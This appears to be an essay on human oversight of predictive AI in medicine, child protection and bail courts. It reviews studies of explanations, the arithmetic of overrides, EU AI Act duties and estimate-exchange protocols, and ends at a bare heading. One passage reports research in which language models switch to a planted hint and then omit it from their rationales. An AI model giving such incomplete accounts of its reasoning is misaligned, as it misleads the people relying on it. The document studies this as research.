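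In a well-known example, a neural network predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who saw the weight on asthma would be alarmed, and rightly so if her hospital planned to use the model to decide who could go home. But the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Defenders of testing conclude that hospitals should use a model only for the exact decision on which it has been validated. That is good advice, but seeing the weight on asthma is also a quick way to find out that a hospital is about to use the model for a different decision.

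Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that favouring interpretability over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that even a very accurate model doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it. Lim and colleagues say that hospitals should weigh the value of reasons against accuracy, and that reasons are less valuable in an emergency, when nobody has time to think them through. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much reasons improve experts' decisions, which experiments can measure.

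### What happened when people saw explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an influential early study, tested explanations in judging whether reviews were positive or negative and in solving logic problems. People and the AI together did better than either alone. But *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations.

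In a 2023 randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Recommendations from a systematically biased AI made the clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Lim and colleagues conclude that developers should design better explanations and that clinicians need training in how AI works. Training may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of it and still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

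Visual explanations did help in a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite in their defense of post-hoc explanations. Radiologists used an AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. When they also saw saliency maps, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the AI's output alone. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Explanations need to have both effects to help experts revise correctly, and few explanations have had both.

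More commonly, explanations simply lead people to follow the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI that combined several types of data. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, participants successfully overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

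Explanations like these can still raise overall accuracy. If we take both changes at face value, participants gained 4.7 points when the AI was right and lost 2.3 when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy would rise as long as the AI was right more than about a third of the time. But a hospital could get the same benefit by telling its doctors to trust the AI a little more. Experts who improve in this way defer more to the AI without getting better at telling which of its answers to doubt.

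The effect may depend on who reads the explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations, some of them written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. This fits the argument for critical engagement, because judging a medical explanation requires medical knowledge. Results from the general public may therefore make explanations look worse than they are for specialists.

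*Critical Thinking in AI-Assisted Deontologically-Governed Professional Decision-Making* (Korosec-Serfaty, Léger and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with practicing professionals from fields with formal codes of duty. The experiments measured critical thinking with questionnaires, behavior and neuroscience methods. Minimal explanations of what had caused an output encouraged analytical reasoning when the AI was consistently reliable. When its reliability varied, the professionals' uncertainty about the AI, rather than the explanations, made them think harder, and adding the AI's confidence scores restored only a little of the explanations' benefit. So the explanations helped most when the professionals had the least reason to doubt the AI, and more analytical thinking does not necessarily lead to the right answer.

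### Explanations that let the expert verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that the results are so mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the AI found it.

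With explanations as good as this, even a terrible AI is useful. In another of their examples, the AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but people can always tell when. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time on her own accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld call it complementary performance when an expert working with an AI does better than either the AI or the expert alone. Always deferring to whichever of the two has the better record cannot achieve this, because it can only match the better one.

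Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five people and the AI together outperformed either alone. Of the 24 in which they judged that the explanation did not, 21 showed no such improvement. The other three, which include both of Bansal's tasks, showed an improvement that the explanations may not have caused. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other question answering, where an answer is much easier to confirm than a diagnosis.

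Most explanations of medical predictions don't let doctors check whether the prediction is correct. If a model estimates that a patient has a 40 percent risk of dying and attributes part of that risk to her age, the doctor can confirm her age but not the 40 percent. The prediction may be wrong even if the explanation looks sensible. Doctors also sometimes reject a correct prediction along with the silly reason the model gave for it.

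Verification comes in degrees, though, and Fok and Weld allow that an explanation can help just by making it easier. That may be why the saliency maps worked for the radiologists in Senoner's study. A map shows a radiologist where to look, and she can recognize a lesion when she sees it. If she finds nothing in the highlighted area, however, the rest of the lung could still contain a lesion. A map of a hand would be much less useful to the pediatric radiologist with the bone-age estimate. It might have shown her that the tool relied on the wrist, but she would still have had no way to confirm 11 years and 8 months.

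Clinicians seem to want something they can compare with their own observations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the development of a tool that predicts the risk of cerebral palsy. The developers first released it without explanations to find out what clinicians would ask for. In one case the tool predicted an 8 percent risk, and one clinician saw signs of the condition while two others did not. She moved the recording to the moment where she had noticed the signs, and the group compared what they saw with what the AI had detected. This surprised the developers, who had expected clinicians to ask for technical explanations of how the system worked.

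### Reasoning cues in intensive care

Treatment decisions are a harder test for the theory because often no single treatment is clearly right. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman et al., 2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give, whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure, and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics. The researchers observed six intensive-care teams and then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud as they treated four complex cases, three of them with AI support.

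The system found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. Different versions of the display showed what was unusual about the case, how often other doctors had chosen a treatment, or how similar patients had fared. In some versions, the doctor could select a treatment and see the estimated risk among patients who had received it. This is close to a counterfactual, but doctors may have chosen that treatment for patients who were already healthier, so a lower risk doesn't prove that it would help the current patient.

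One display flagged that a patient had a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. Her notes recorded a recent ultrasound that had found no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further evidence about her heart and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave her more than a liter. Although the flag was a reason to give less fluid, it led the four physicians to resolve their uncertainty about her heart, while those without AI had responded to it with caution. The features that made a patient typical, which are closer to an ordinary explanation of a prediction, did not visibly influence any of the physicians.

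The physicians also came up with their own explanations. One was surprised that similar patients had done best when doctors stopped both fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The physician then thought of propofol, a sedative that can lower blood pressure and might explain the problem, and decided to give some fluid but stop treatment if the patient improved. This resembles Dr. F's guess that bits of bone had caused the lung tool's error. The propofol explanation was a hypothesis about the patient, so the physician could test it.

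None of these displays let the physicians verify that a treatment was right. If the displays helped, they did so by prompting the physicians to return to the patient with a better question. Fok and Weld's theory leaves out this kind of help. But the study did not measure whether the physicians made better decisions as a result.

In a follow-up study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 228 critical-care physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician treated four to six difficult cases, including one without AI. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if the physician chose a top-rated treatment.

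| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | If the physician had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommendations were mostly poor, but physicians who saw just one still did much better than the recommendation. When it was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away, such as the same amount of fluid with a different drug plan. These treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further away. Several physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt as if somebody were watching and judging the decision.

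The result is compatible with Fok and Weld, since physicians using any of the three formats did not outperform unaided physicians by more than chance could explain. The single recommendation came closest, and it included no explanation. The extra options were meant to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning, but some found conflicting suggestions frustrating and may have spent their effort on making sense of the AI rather than the patient. Reading an explanation also takes time that a busy expert would otherwise spend on something else.

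### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although a fair number of them contained errors.

A rationale can also be free of errors and still be unfaithful. Researchers can test for this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint at a different answer, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects cancer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the note probably caused the switch, so a faithful rationale should mention it. Suppose the note changes 40 out of 100 answers, and only 10 of the new rationales mention it. The other 30 may give sound medical reasons, but they leave out what changed the answer. The test detects only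 omissions of the planted hint, so a model that passes may still be unfaithful in other ways.

Lim and colleagues compare a language model that justifies another model's outputs to a brilliant rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. The speeches should reassure nobody, because they would be just as good if the doctor were wrong. By Bayes' rule, a rationale that would sound equally convincing whether or not the answer was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the expert's mind.

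Citations might help more, because the expert can read the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

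Whether they changed their minds was closely related to whether they thought that at least one source supported CORA.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The 35 percent is worrying, although it rests on only 23 decisions. The physicians had reason to favor CORA when they saw support for its answer, because when only one of them was right, it was CORA in 121 of 144 cases. The study can't show that the citations caused physicians to change their answers, because the researchers did not vary the citations. A physician who already half believes an answer may be quicker to see support for it.

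The citations were weaker evidence than they may have seemed. On the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, a majority found support for about 85 percent of CORA's right answers and about 46 percent of its wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of apparent support was only about 1.9. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5 percent of the time, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. The citations did not allow enough verification by Fok and Weld's standard, because an accurate description of a skin disease doesn't establish whether this patient has it, in the way a source can establish where Einstein was born.

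Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than being able to verify the answer. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be good. Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that an explanation may not need to be literally true of a model to help people understand it, since scientists learn a great deal from idealizations that are literally false.

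Lim and colleagues agree that an unfaithful justification can sometimes prompt useful thinking, but they see an advantage in the model's actual reasoning. If a model has predicted well for thousands of patients, its reasoning has been tested on all of them. Nobody has tested a justification invented afterwards, so even a logical one may predict badly for the next patient.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different revisions. Suppose a language model tells the radiologist that the spot is a nodule because it stops abruptly from one image to the next. If she checks and confirms this, she is justified in revising her judgment of the case even if the model never used that fact, just as she would be if a colleague had decided on a hunch and then given the same reason. She also has to look for evidence against a nodule, since a rationale written to defend an answer tends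 to leave out opposing evidence. And she has learned nothing about how the model finds nodules, so she has no new reason to trust it on the next scan.

An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, causes more trouble when it is false. Suppose the explanation cites growth since an earlier scan, and the radiologist finds that there was no earlier scan. If the explanation was faithful, the answer rested on a mistake and she can largely disregard it. If it was unfaithful, the model may have detected something real in the image, and its answer still deserves most of the weight that the model's track record justifies. She usually can't tell which is the case.

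## When an expert can rightly overrule a model

Even if a radiologist can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, she still has to decide whether to overrule the model. Overruling it generally makes sense only if she is usually right when she does. An expert can be right about most cases overall and still be wrong about most of the ones where she overrules the model.

### The arithmetic of overriding

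Suppose a model classifies 100 spots as nodules or harmless tissue and gets 90 right, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A radiologist overrides it on 10 spots. There are only two possible answers, so each override either corrects a mistake or creates one:

right answers = 90 + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

| Correct overrides out of 10 | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
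| 1 | 82 |
| 3 | 86 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 7 | 94 |
| 10 | 100 |

To break even, she needs five of her ten overrides to be correct, which means finding half of the model's ten mistakes in ten tries. If she picked the ten spots at random, she could expect to find only one mistake, and the total would fall to 82.

She can be good at her job and still be wrong most of the time when she disagrees with the model. Suppose she would get 80 of the 100 spots right on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. She would be right on 8 of the 10 spots that the model gets wrong, and wrong on 18 of the 90 that it gets right. They would then disagree on 26 spots, and she would be right on only 8 of them, or 31 percent. Even if she got 89 right on her own, she would be wrong in slightly more than half of the disagreements.

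To beat the model, she needs a sign that separates its mistakes from its correct answers. The odds that an answer is wrong start at 1 to 9, so by Bayes' rule the sign must be more than nine times as common among the wrong answers as among the right ones. Suppose scars from old operations sometimes cause the model to make mistakes, and patients' notes mention such a scar for 6 of its 10 mistakes and 4 of its 90 correct answers. The likelihood ratio is then 13.5. If she overrides the model on those ten spots, she will be right on six, and the number of correct answers will rise from 90 to 92. She doesn't have to know how the model works, but she needs good grounds for thinking that scars matter this much.

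The threshold of one half also depends on the two mistakes being equally bad. If missing a nodule is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should override a verdict of "harmless" whenever she puts the chance of a nodule above 1 in 11. These overrides can be worth making even if most of them are wrong. She should override a verdict of "nodule" only if she is at least about 91 percent sure that the spot is harmless.

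### Call workers who saw wrong scores

In child protection, too, some mistakes do more harm than others. Failing to investigate a report of abuse may leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation puts a family through an intrusive visit.

Since August 2016, call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate a report. The model uses public records on the family, such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history, to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the software flags the case, and a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

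De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when a technical fault made the software enter zeros for some facts that were in the records, so that some of the scores were wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen, most of which were right or nearly right.

Workers investigated 66 percent of the flagged cases, but only 57 percent of the flagged cases that the correct score would not have flagged. They compensated better for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been well founded, since social workers who visited the families accepted for services more than half of the cases whose score was too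 low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

The tool gave no explanations and did not display the facts behind a score. But the workers knew what the caller had said, which was not part of the calculation. They could also look the family up in the county's records, where the history was still correct, and they had learned to assess such records before the tool existed. A worker who read about several earlier cases of neglect could see that a family was high-risk without knowing why the score was low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the facts behind the score might have helped them spot the fault, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop looking at the records.

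The study is weaker evidence that people can catch a model's own errors. It counts a score as "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct data. Workers who had the correct data could compensate for the fault and still be unable to tell when a properly calculated score was misleading. They may not have noticed anything odd about the scores, and may have decided from the call and the records alone. Still, they did not ignore the tool altogether. For cases with a correct score in the flagged range, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the county introduced the tool, and they went along with most of the mistaken flags.

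### Bail judges who overrode a simple tool

A bail judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A tool adds up points for factors such as age and earlier arrests, and recommends release or detention. This tool was not a black box, because the judges were trained in the scoring system and could see the factors. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

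It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. A lenient judge may also see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at predicting it. To keep leniency from counting as bad judgment, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

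Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for different score cutoffs.

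They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool would have. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if they had released everybody. So the defendants they kept in jail seem, on average, to have been less of a risk than those they released.

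The other 10 percent of judges beat the tool. The researchers could not identify them with much certainty, so they used a looser standard to study what set good judges apart, counting a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90 percent. High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often and used its factors in nearly the same way. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be high-skill.

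High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information outside the score. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicts misconduct well. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing in which another defendant was accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed.

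*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, calls the evidence about the better judges suggestive because the sample had only 62 judges. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is better supported, since it remained when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct and looked at different groups of defendants.

### A field experiment with an unexplained score

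A more recent study found that people did well when they were free to disregard a score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They knew what kind of data the model used and that the score didn't take the current allegation into account, but they got no explanation of individual scores.

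Children in the families with a score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect was also lower, and that difference met the standard (p = 0.046).

The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated about the same share of reports with it as without it and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. But when a team had the score, the children it decided not to investigate went on to have fewer of these hospital visits, so the teams had apparently become better at choosing which children to investigate. Their notes also mentioned family structure and changes over time somewhat more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history,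 which let them concentrate on the new allegation.

The trial tested the effect of access to a score, so it cannot show whether any particular decision against a score was right. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to rely on modeling because letting the algorithm decide would have been illegal and impractical.

The teams also had a reason to depart from the score even when it was accurate, because the model predicted placement in foster care and the teams had to decide whether an investigation would help. A child with a long history in the system may have a high score and still gain little from another visit if an investigator came a month ago.

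### What makes an override sound

An expert needs some way to pick out the model's errors to be right in more than half of her overrides, and this usually means having information the model lacks. She needs a judgment of her own to notice when the model's output conflicts with it, and time to look into the conflict. Feedback on past overrides would show her whether she is good at this. She also needs the authority to act on her conclusion without penalty.

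| | Allegheny County | Colorado | Bail court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the model lacked | The call, and correct records | The current allegation | Details such as mental illness |
| Own view first | Unclear | Partly: teams heard the allegation before seeing the score | No: the recommendation came with the facts |
| Feedback | Limited | Limited | Limited, and none on detained defendants |
| Time | Enough to look at records | Often minutes, but longer for some cases | Short, with hearings under five minutes |
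| Authority | Supervisor's approval needed for flagged cases | Full | Full |
| Result | Workers partly made up for wrong scores | Fewer signs of harm to children | Most judges did worse than the tool |

**Information.** People in all three places knew things that the model did not, so extra information cannot be enough to justify overruling it. In the two child-welfare agencies, much of this information bore directly on the decision, because a caller's allegation is the reason for considering an investigation. The judges had both useful and useless details, and most of them could not tell which were which. An expert should therefore have information that the model lacks and that she has good reason to think predicts the outcome. Clinical history met this standard for Agarwal's radiologists, who became more accurate when they saw it.

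A radiologist who sees the tool's circle before forming her own view can't be sure whether she would have found the spot herself, and the circle may affect where she looks next. Writing down her judgment first also gives the hospital a record of who was right when she and the tool disagreed. But people may defend an answer they have committed to, and Agarwal's radiologists already gave the AI too little weight. The Colorado teams heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, though they made their decision afterwards, while the bail judges got the recommendation in the same report as the facts. This is only weak evidence that forming a view first helps, because the cases differ in many other ways and none of the three studies varied the order.

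The bail judges got little feedback on their overrides. If a judge wrongly detained somebody, nothing happened to reveal the mistake. If a judge released somebody who then committed a serious crime, the new case usually went to a different judge. The Colorado teams could also miss their mistakes, because many families heard nothing further from the agency after the team decided against an investigation. The teams still did well, so feedback can't be necessary for good decisions. But without it, the judges in the worst 90 percent had no way to find out that they were in that group.

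Even complete feedback is informative only after many cases. If 7 of a radiologist's 10 overrides are right, she may have been lucky, since someone who is right half the time would do at least that well in about 17 percent of sets of 10. If 70 of 100 are right, luck is a very unlikely explanation.

An override can also change the outcome used to judge whether it was right. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers in Georgia who could supervise people more or less strictly than an algorithm recommended. Stricter overrides led to less reoffending. This suggests the extra supervision worked, but it does not show that the officers were right about who was dangerous, because stricter supervision might have had the same effect on anyone.

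De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the call workers had time to look at the original records. In Colorado, the benefits were concentrated in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but those cases were also harder, so the extra time may not have caused the benefits. The better bail judges worked under much the same time limits as the others. The case for giving experts more time is stronger when they have evidence they could check but too little time to check it, as with the radiologists who had under three minutes per mammogram.

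Authority to override a model allows bad overrides as well as good ones. The bail judges could override the tool for any reason, and most of them did so badly. A modest obstacle does not seem to prevent bad overrides either, since workers in Allegheny County declined to investigate a third of flagged cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

Penalties can be less obvious than a supervisor's veto. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before facing reelection. Misconduct barely changed, so the judges had apparently become more cautious but no more accurate. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in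 marginal cases, and that this pattern is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they had followed a recommendation. A judge who follows a tool for this reason may not have changed her mind about the defendant.

Supervisors can make matters worse by favoring the tool's recommendation over the expert's judgment. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes how American immigration officers kept relying on a tool after it stopped recommending release in June 2017. They overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule their decisions to release someone.

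### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Under Article 26, organizations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires experts to record their own view first, or anyone to tell them how their overrides turned out.

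These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

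Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient could not use it to ask about the lung tool.

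When the right takes effect is less clear. Under the original timetable, Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not change that. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that duties the amendments do not address keep their old dates. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. So the right is probably formally in force, but a deployer could argue that nobody can use it yet.

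People can also receive an explanation without getting a chance to change the decision. European data protection law lets people contest certain decisions that a machine makes alone, and as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. But Article 86 by itself only gives people a right to an explanation. Their objection only amounts to a challenge if it reaches someone who is willing and able to reconsider.

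### Can someone who cannot see the reasons meet these duties?

The best argument that experts can rightly overrule a black-box model is that Article 14 requires effective oversight of a system but does not expressly require access to the reasons for every output. The workers in Allegheny County provided useful oversight without seeing those reasons. They saw only a number, yet disregarded it in many of the cases where it was wrong. The bail judges could see every factor in the score, but this was not enough to make their oversight useful, as an estimated 90 percent of them did worse than the tool would have done.

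The argument against starts from the duty to interpret an output correctly. The pediatric radiologists were free to reject any of the bone-age tool's estimates, but they had nothing else to check them against, so they had no good way to tell which ones to reject. An employer or hospital that calls this arrangement human oversight is making the expert take the blame for the model's mistakes without giving her the means to catch them.

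I think each argument is right about the cases it fits. An expert with relevant evidence of her own can oversee an opaque model, at least for the kinds of error her evidence would reveal. Without such evidence, she can still know the model's limits and refuse to use it on patients unlike those in its tests. This is also oversight, but it applies to whole groups of cases and can't correct individual wrong answers.

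Explaining a decision to the person it affects raises a similar problem. If an employer considers an applicant's score along with her interview and references, it can explain what role the score played and why it rejected her, even if nobody knows how the model calculated the score. Defenders of opaque tools can fairly say that this is what Article 86 requires. But if the employer rejected her because the score was low, the main element of the decision is a number that nobody there can explain. The employer could generate reasons afterwards, but if they don't reflect how the model calculated the score, she may end up disputing something that didn't affect the result.

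The employer could still tell her what data went into the score. If the software recorded that she had no work experience when she has ten years of it, she can point out the mistake without knowing anything about the model. If the data are correct but the model weighs them badly, she has much less basis for challenging the score.

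## What happens when expert and model answer each other

A model that only produces a score does not change that score when an expert disagrees. Developers could change this by feeding the expert's estimate back into the model. The model would return a new estimate, and the expert could then revise hers. Neither side would have to give a reason. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what two parties can achieve by exchanging estimates in this way.

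### Exchanging only estimates

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who started with the same probabilities cannot now hold different probabilities for a claim if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. The result holds even if their evidence is completely different, but both must update by Bayes' rule, each must be sure that the other does, and each must know what the other could have observed.

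In Aumann's example, two people have a coin that may be biased, and they start out treating every degree of bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2.

It gets harder if neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. Suppose one of them has seen three heads and a tail, and the other's estimate is 1/3. She should move to 1/2 if that estimate comes from four tosses, but only to 4/7, or about 57 percent, if it comes from a single toss. She can't tell from the estimate alone how much evidence is behind it, and the same is true of a model's "33 percent".

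Further rounds can make up for some of this. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that parties who take turns stating and revising their estimates always end up agreeing, if each has only finitely many possible observations. An example adapted from Aumann's paper shows how. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of spot on a scan, and the radiologist can tell them apart only by texture and the model only by brightness.

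| Kind of spot | Texture | Brightness | Nodule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth | Dull | Yes |
| 2 | Smooth | Dull | No |
| 3 | Rough | Dull | No |
| 4 | Rough | Bright | Yes |

The spot is smooth and dull. The radiologist starts with 50 percent, since one of the two smooth kinds is a nodule. Her answer gives the model no information, because she would have said 50 percent about a rough spot too. The model returns 33 percent, since one of the three dull kinds is a nodule. She already knew that smooth spots are dull, so she repeats 50 percent. If the spot had been rough, learning that it was dull would have taken her to zero, so her second answer lets the model rule out the rough kind and move to 50 percent. They would have reached the same number by sharing all their evidence.

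Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational parties can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) goes further and proves that any finite series of estimates could come from two rational parties, unless one party claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one example, the first party stays at 75 percent throughout, while the second answers 25 percent twice and then agrees. A radiologist therefore can't tell from a single exchange whether a model whose estimate stays the same is failing to take hers into account or simply has better information.

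### Calibration instead of perfect rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the unrealistic assumptions that a radiologist and a neural network start from the same probabilities and update perfectly with a condition that a hospital could check from its records. Under this condition, called "conversation calibration", each party has to be calibrated separately for every estimate the other might just have given. For example, among all the cases in which a doctor said 60 percent and the model replied with 40 percent, 40 percent of the patients should have the disease. The model meets the condition if its estimate matches the actual share of patients with the disease for every such pair of numbers in every round.

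This is enough for disagreement to improve accuracy. In the group of patients just described, the average squared error is 0.28 for the doctor's estimate and 0.24 for the model's. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between them, and the same relationship holds for any gap. Each round in which the two are far apart therefore makes the latest estimate more accurate. Because the error can't fall below zero, such rounds can't continue indefinitely, and the two must eventually come close to agreeing.

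Collina and colleagues calculate how long this can take. If both parties meet the condition, they come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most

1/(ε²δ) rounds

The doctor and the model might need 1,000 rounds to get within 10 points of each other in 90 percent of cases. This is a worst case, and it does not depend on how much evidence either side has, but a radiologist with three minutes per patient would not have time for that many rounds. If they exchange only the treatment each would choose, they agree once each rates the other's choice nearly as good as its own, and the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values of ε and δ.

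The method works with any model, however opaque, because an added algorithm keeps the model's replies approximately calibrated whatever the other party does. The doctor's replies must be approximately calibrated too, and no algorithm can guarantee that. Agarwal's radiologists probably would not have met this condition, because they double-counted evidence that they and the AI had in common. Both parties also have to receive the right answer after each case, which for many diagnoses takes years or never happens.

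### Two coins

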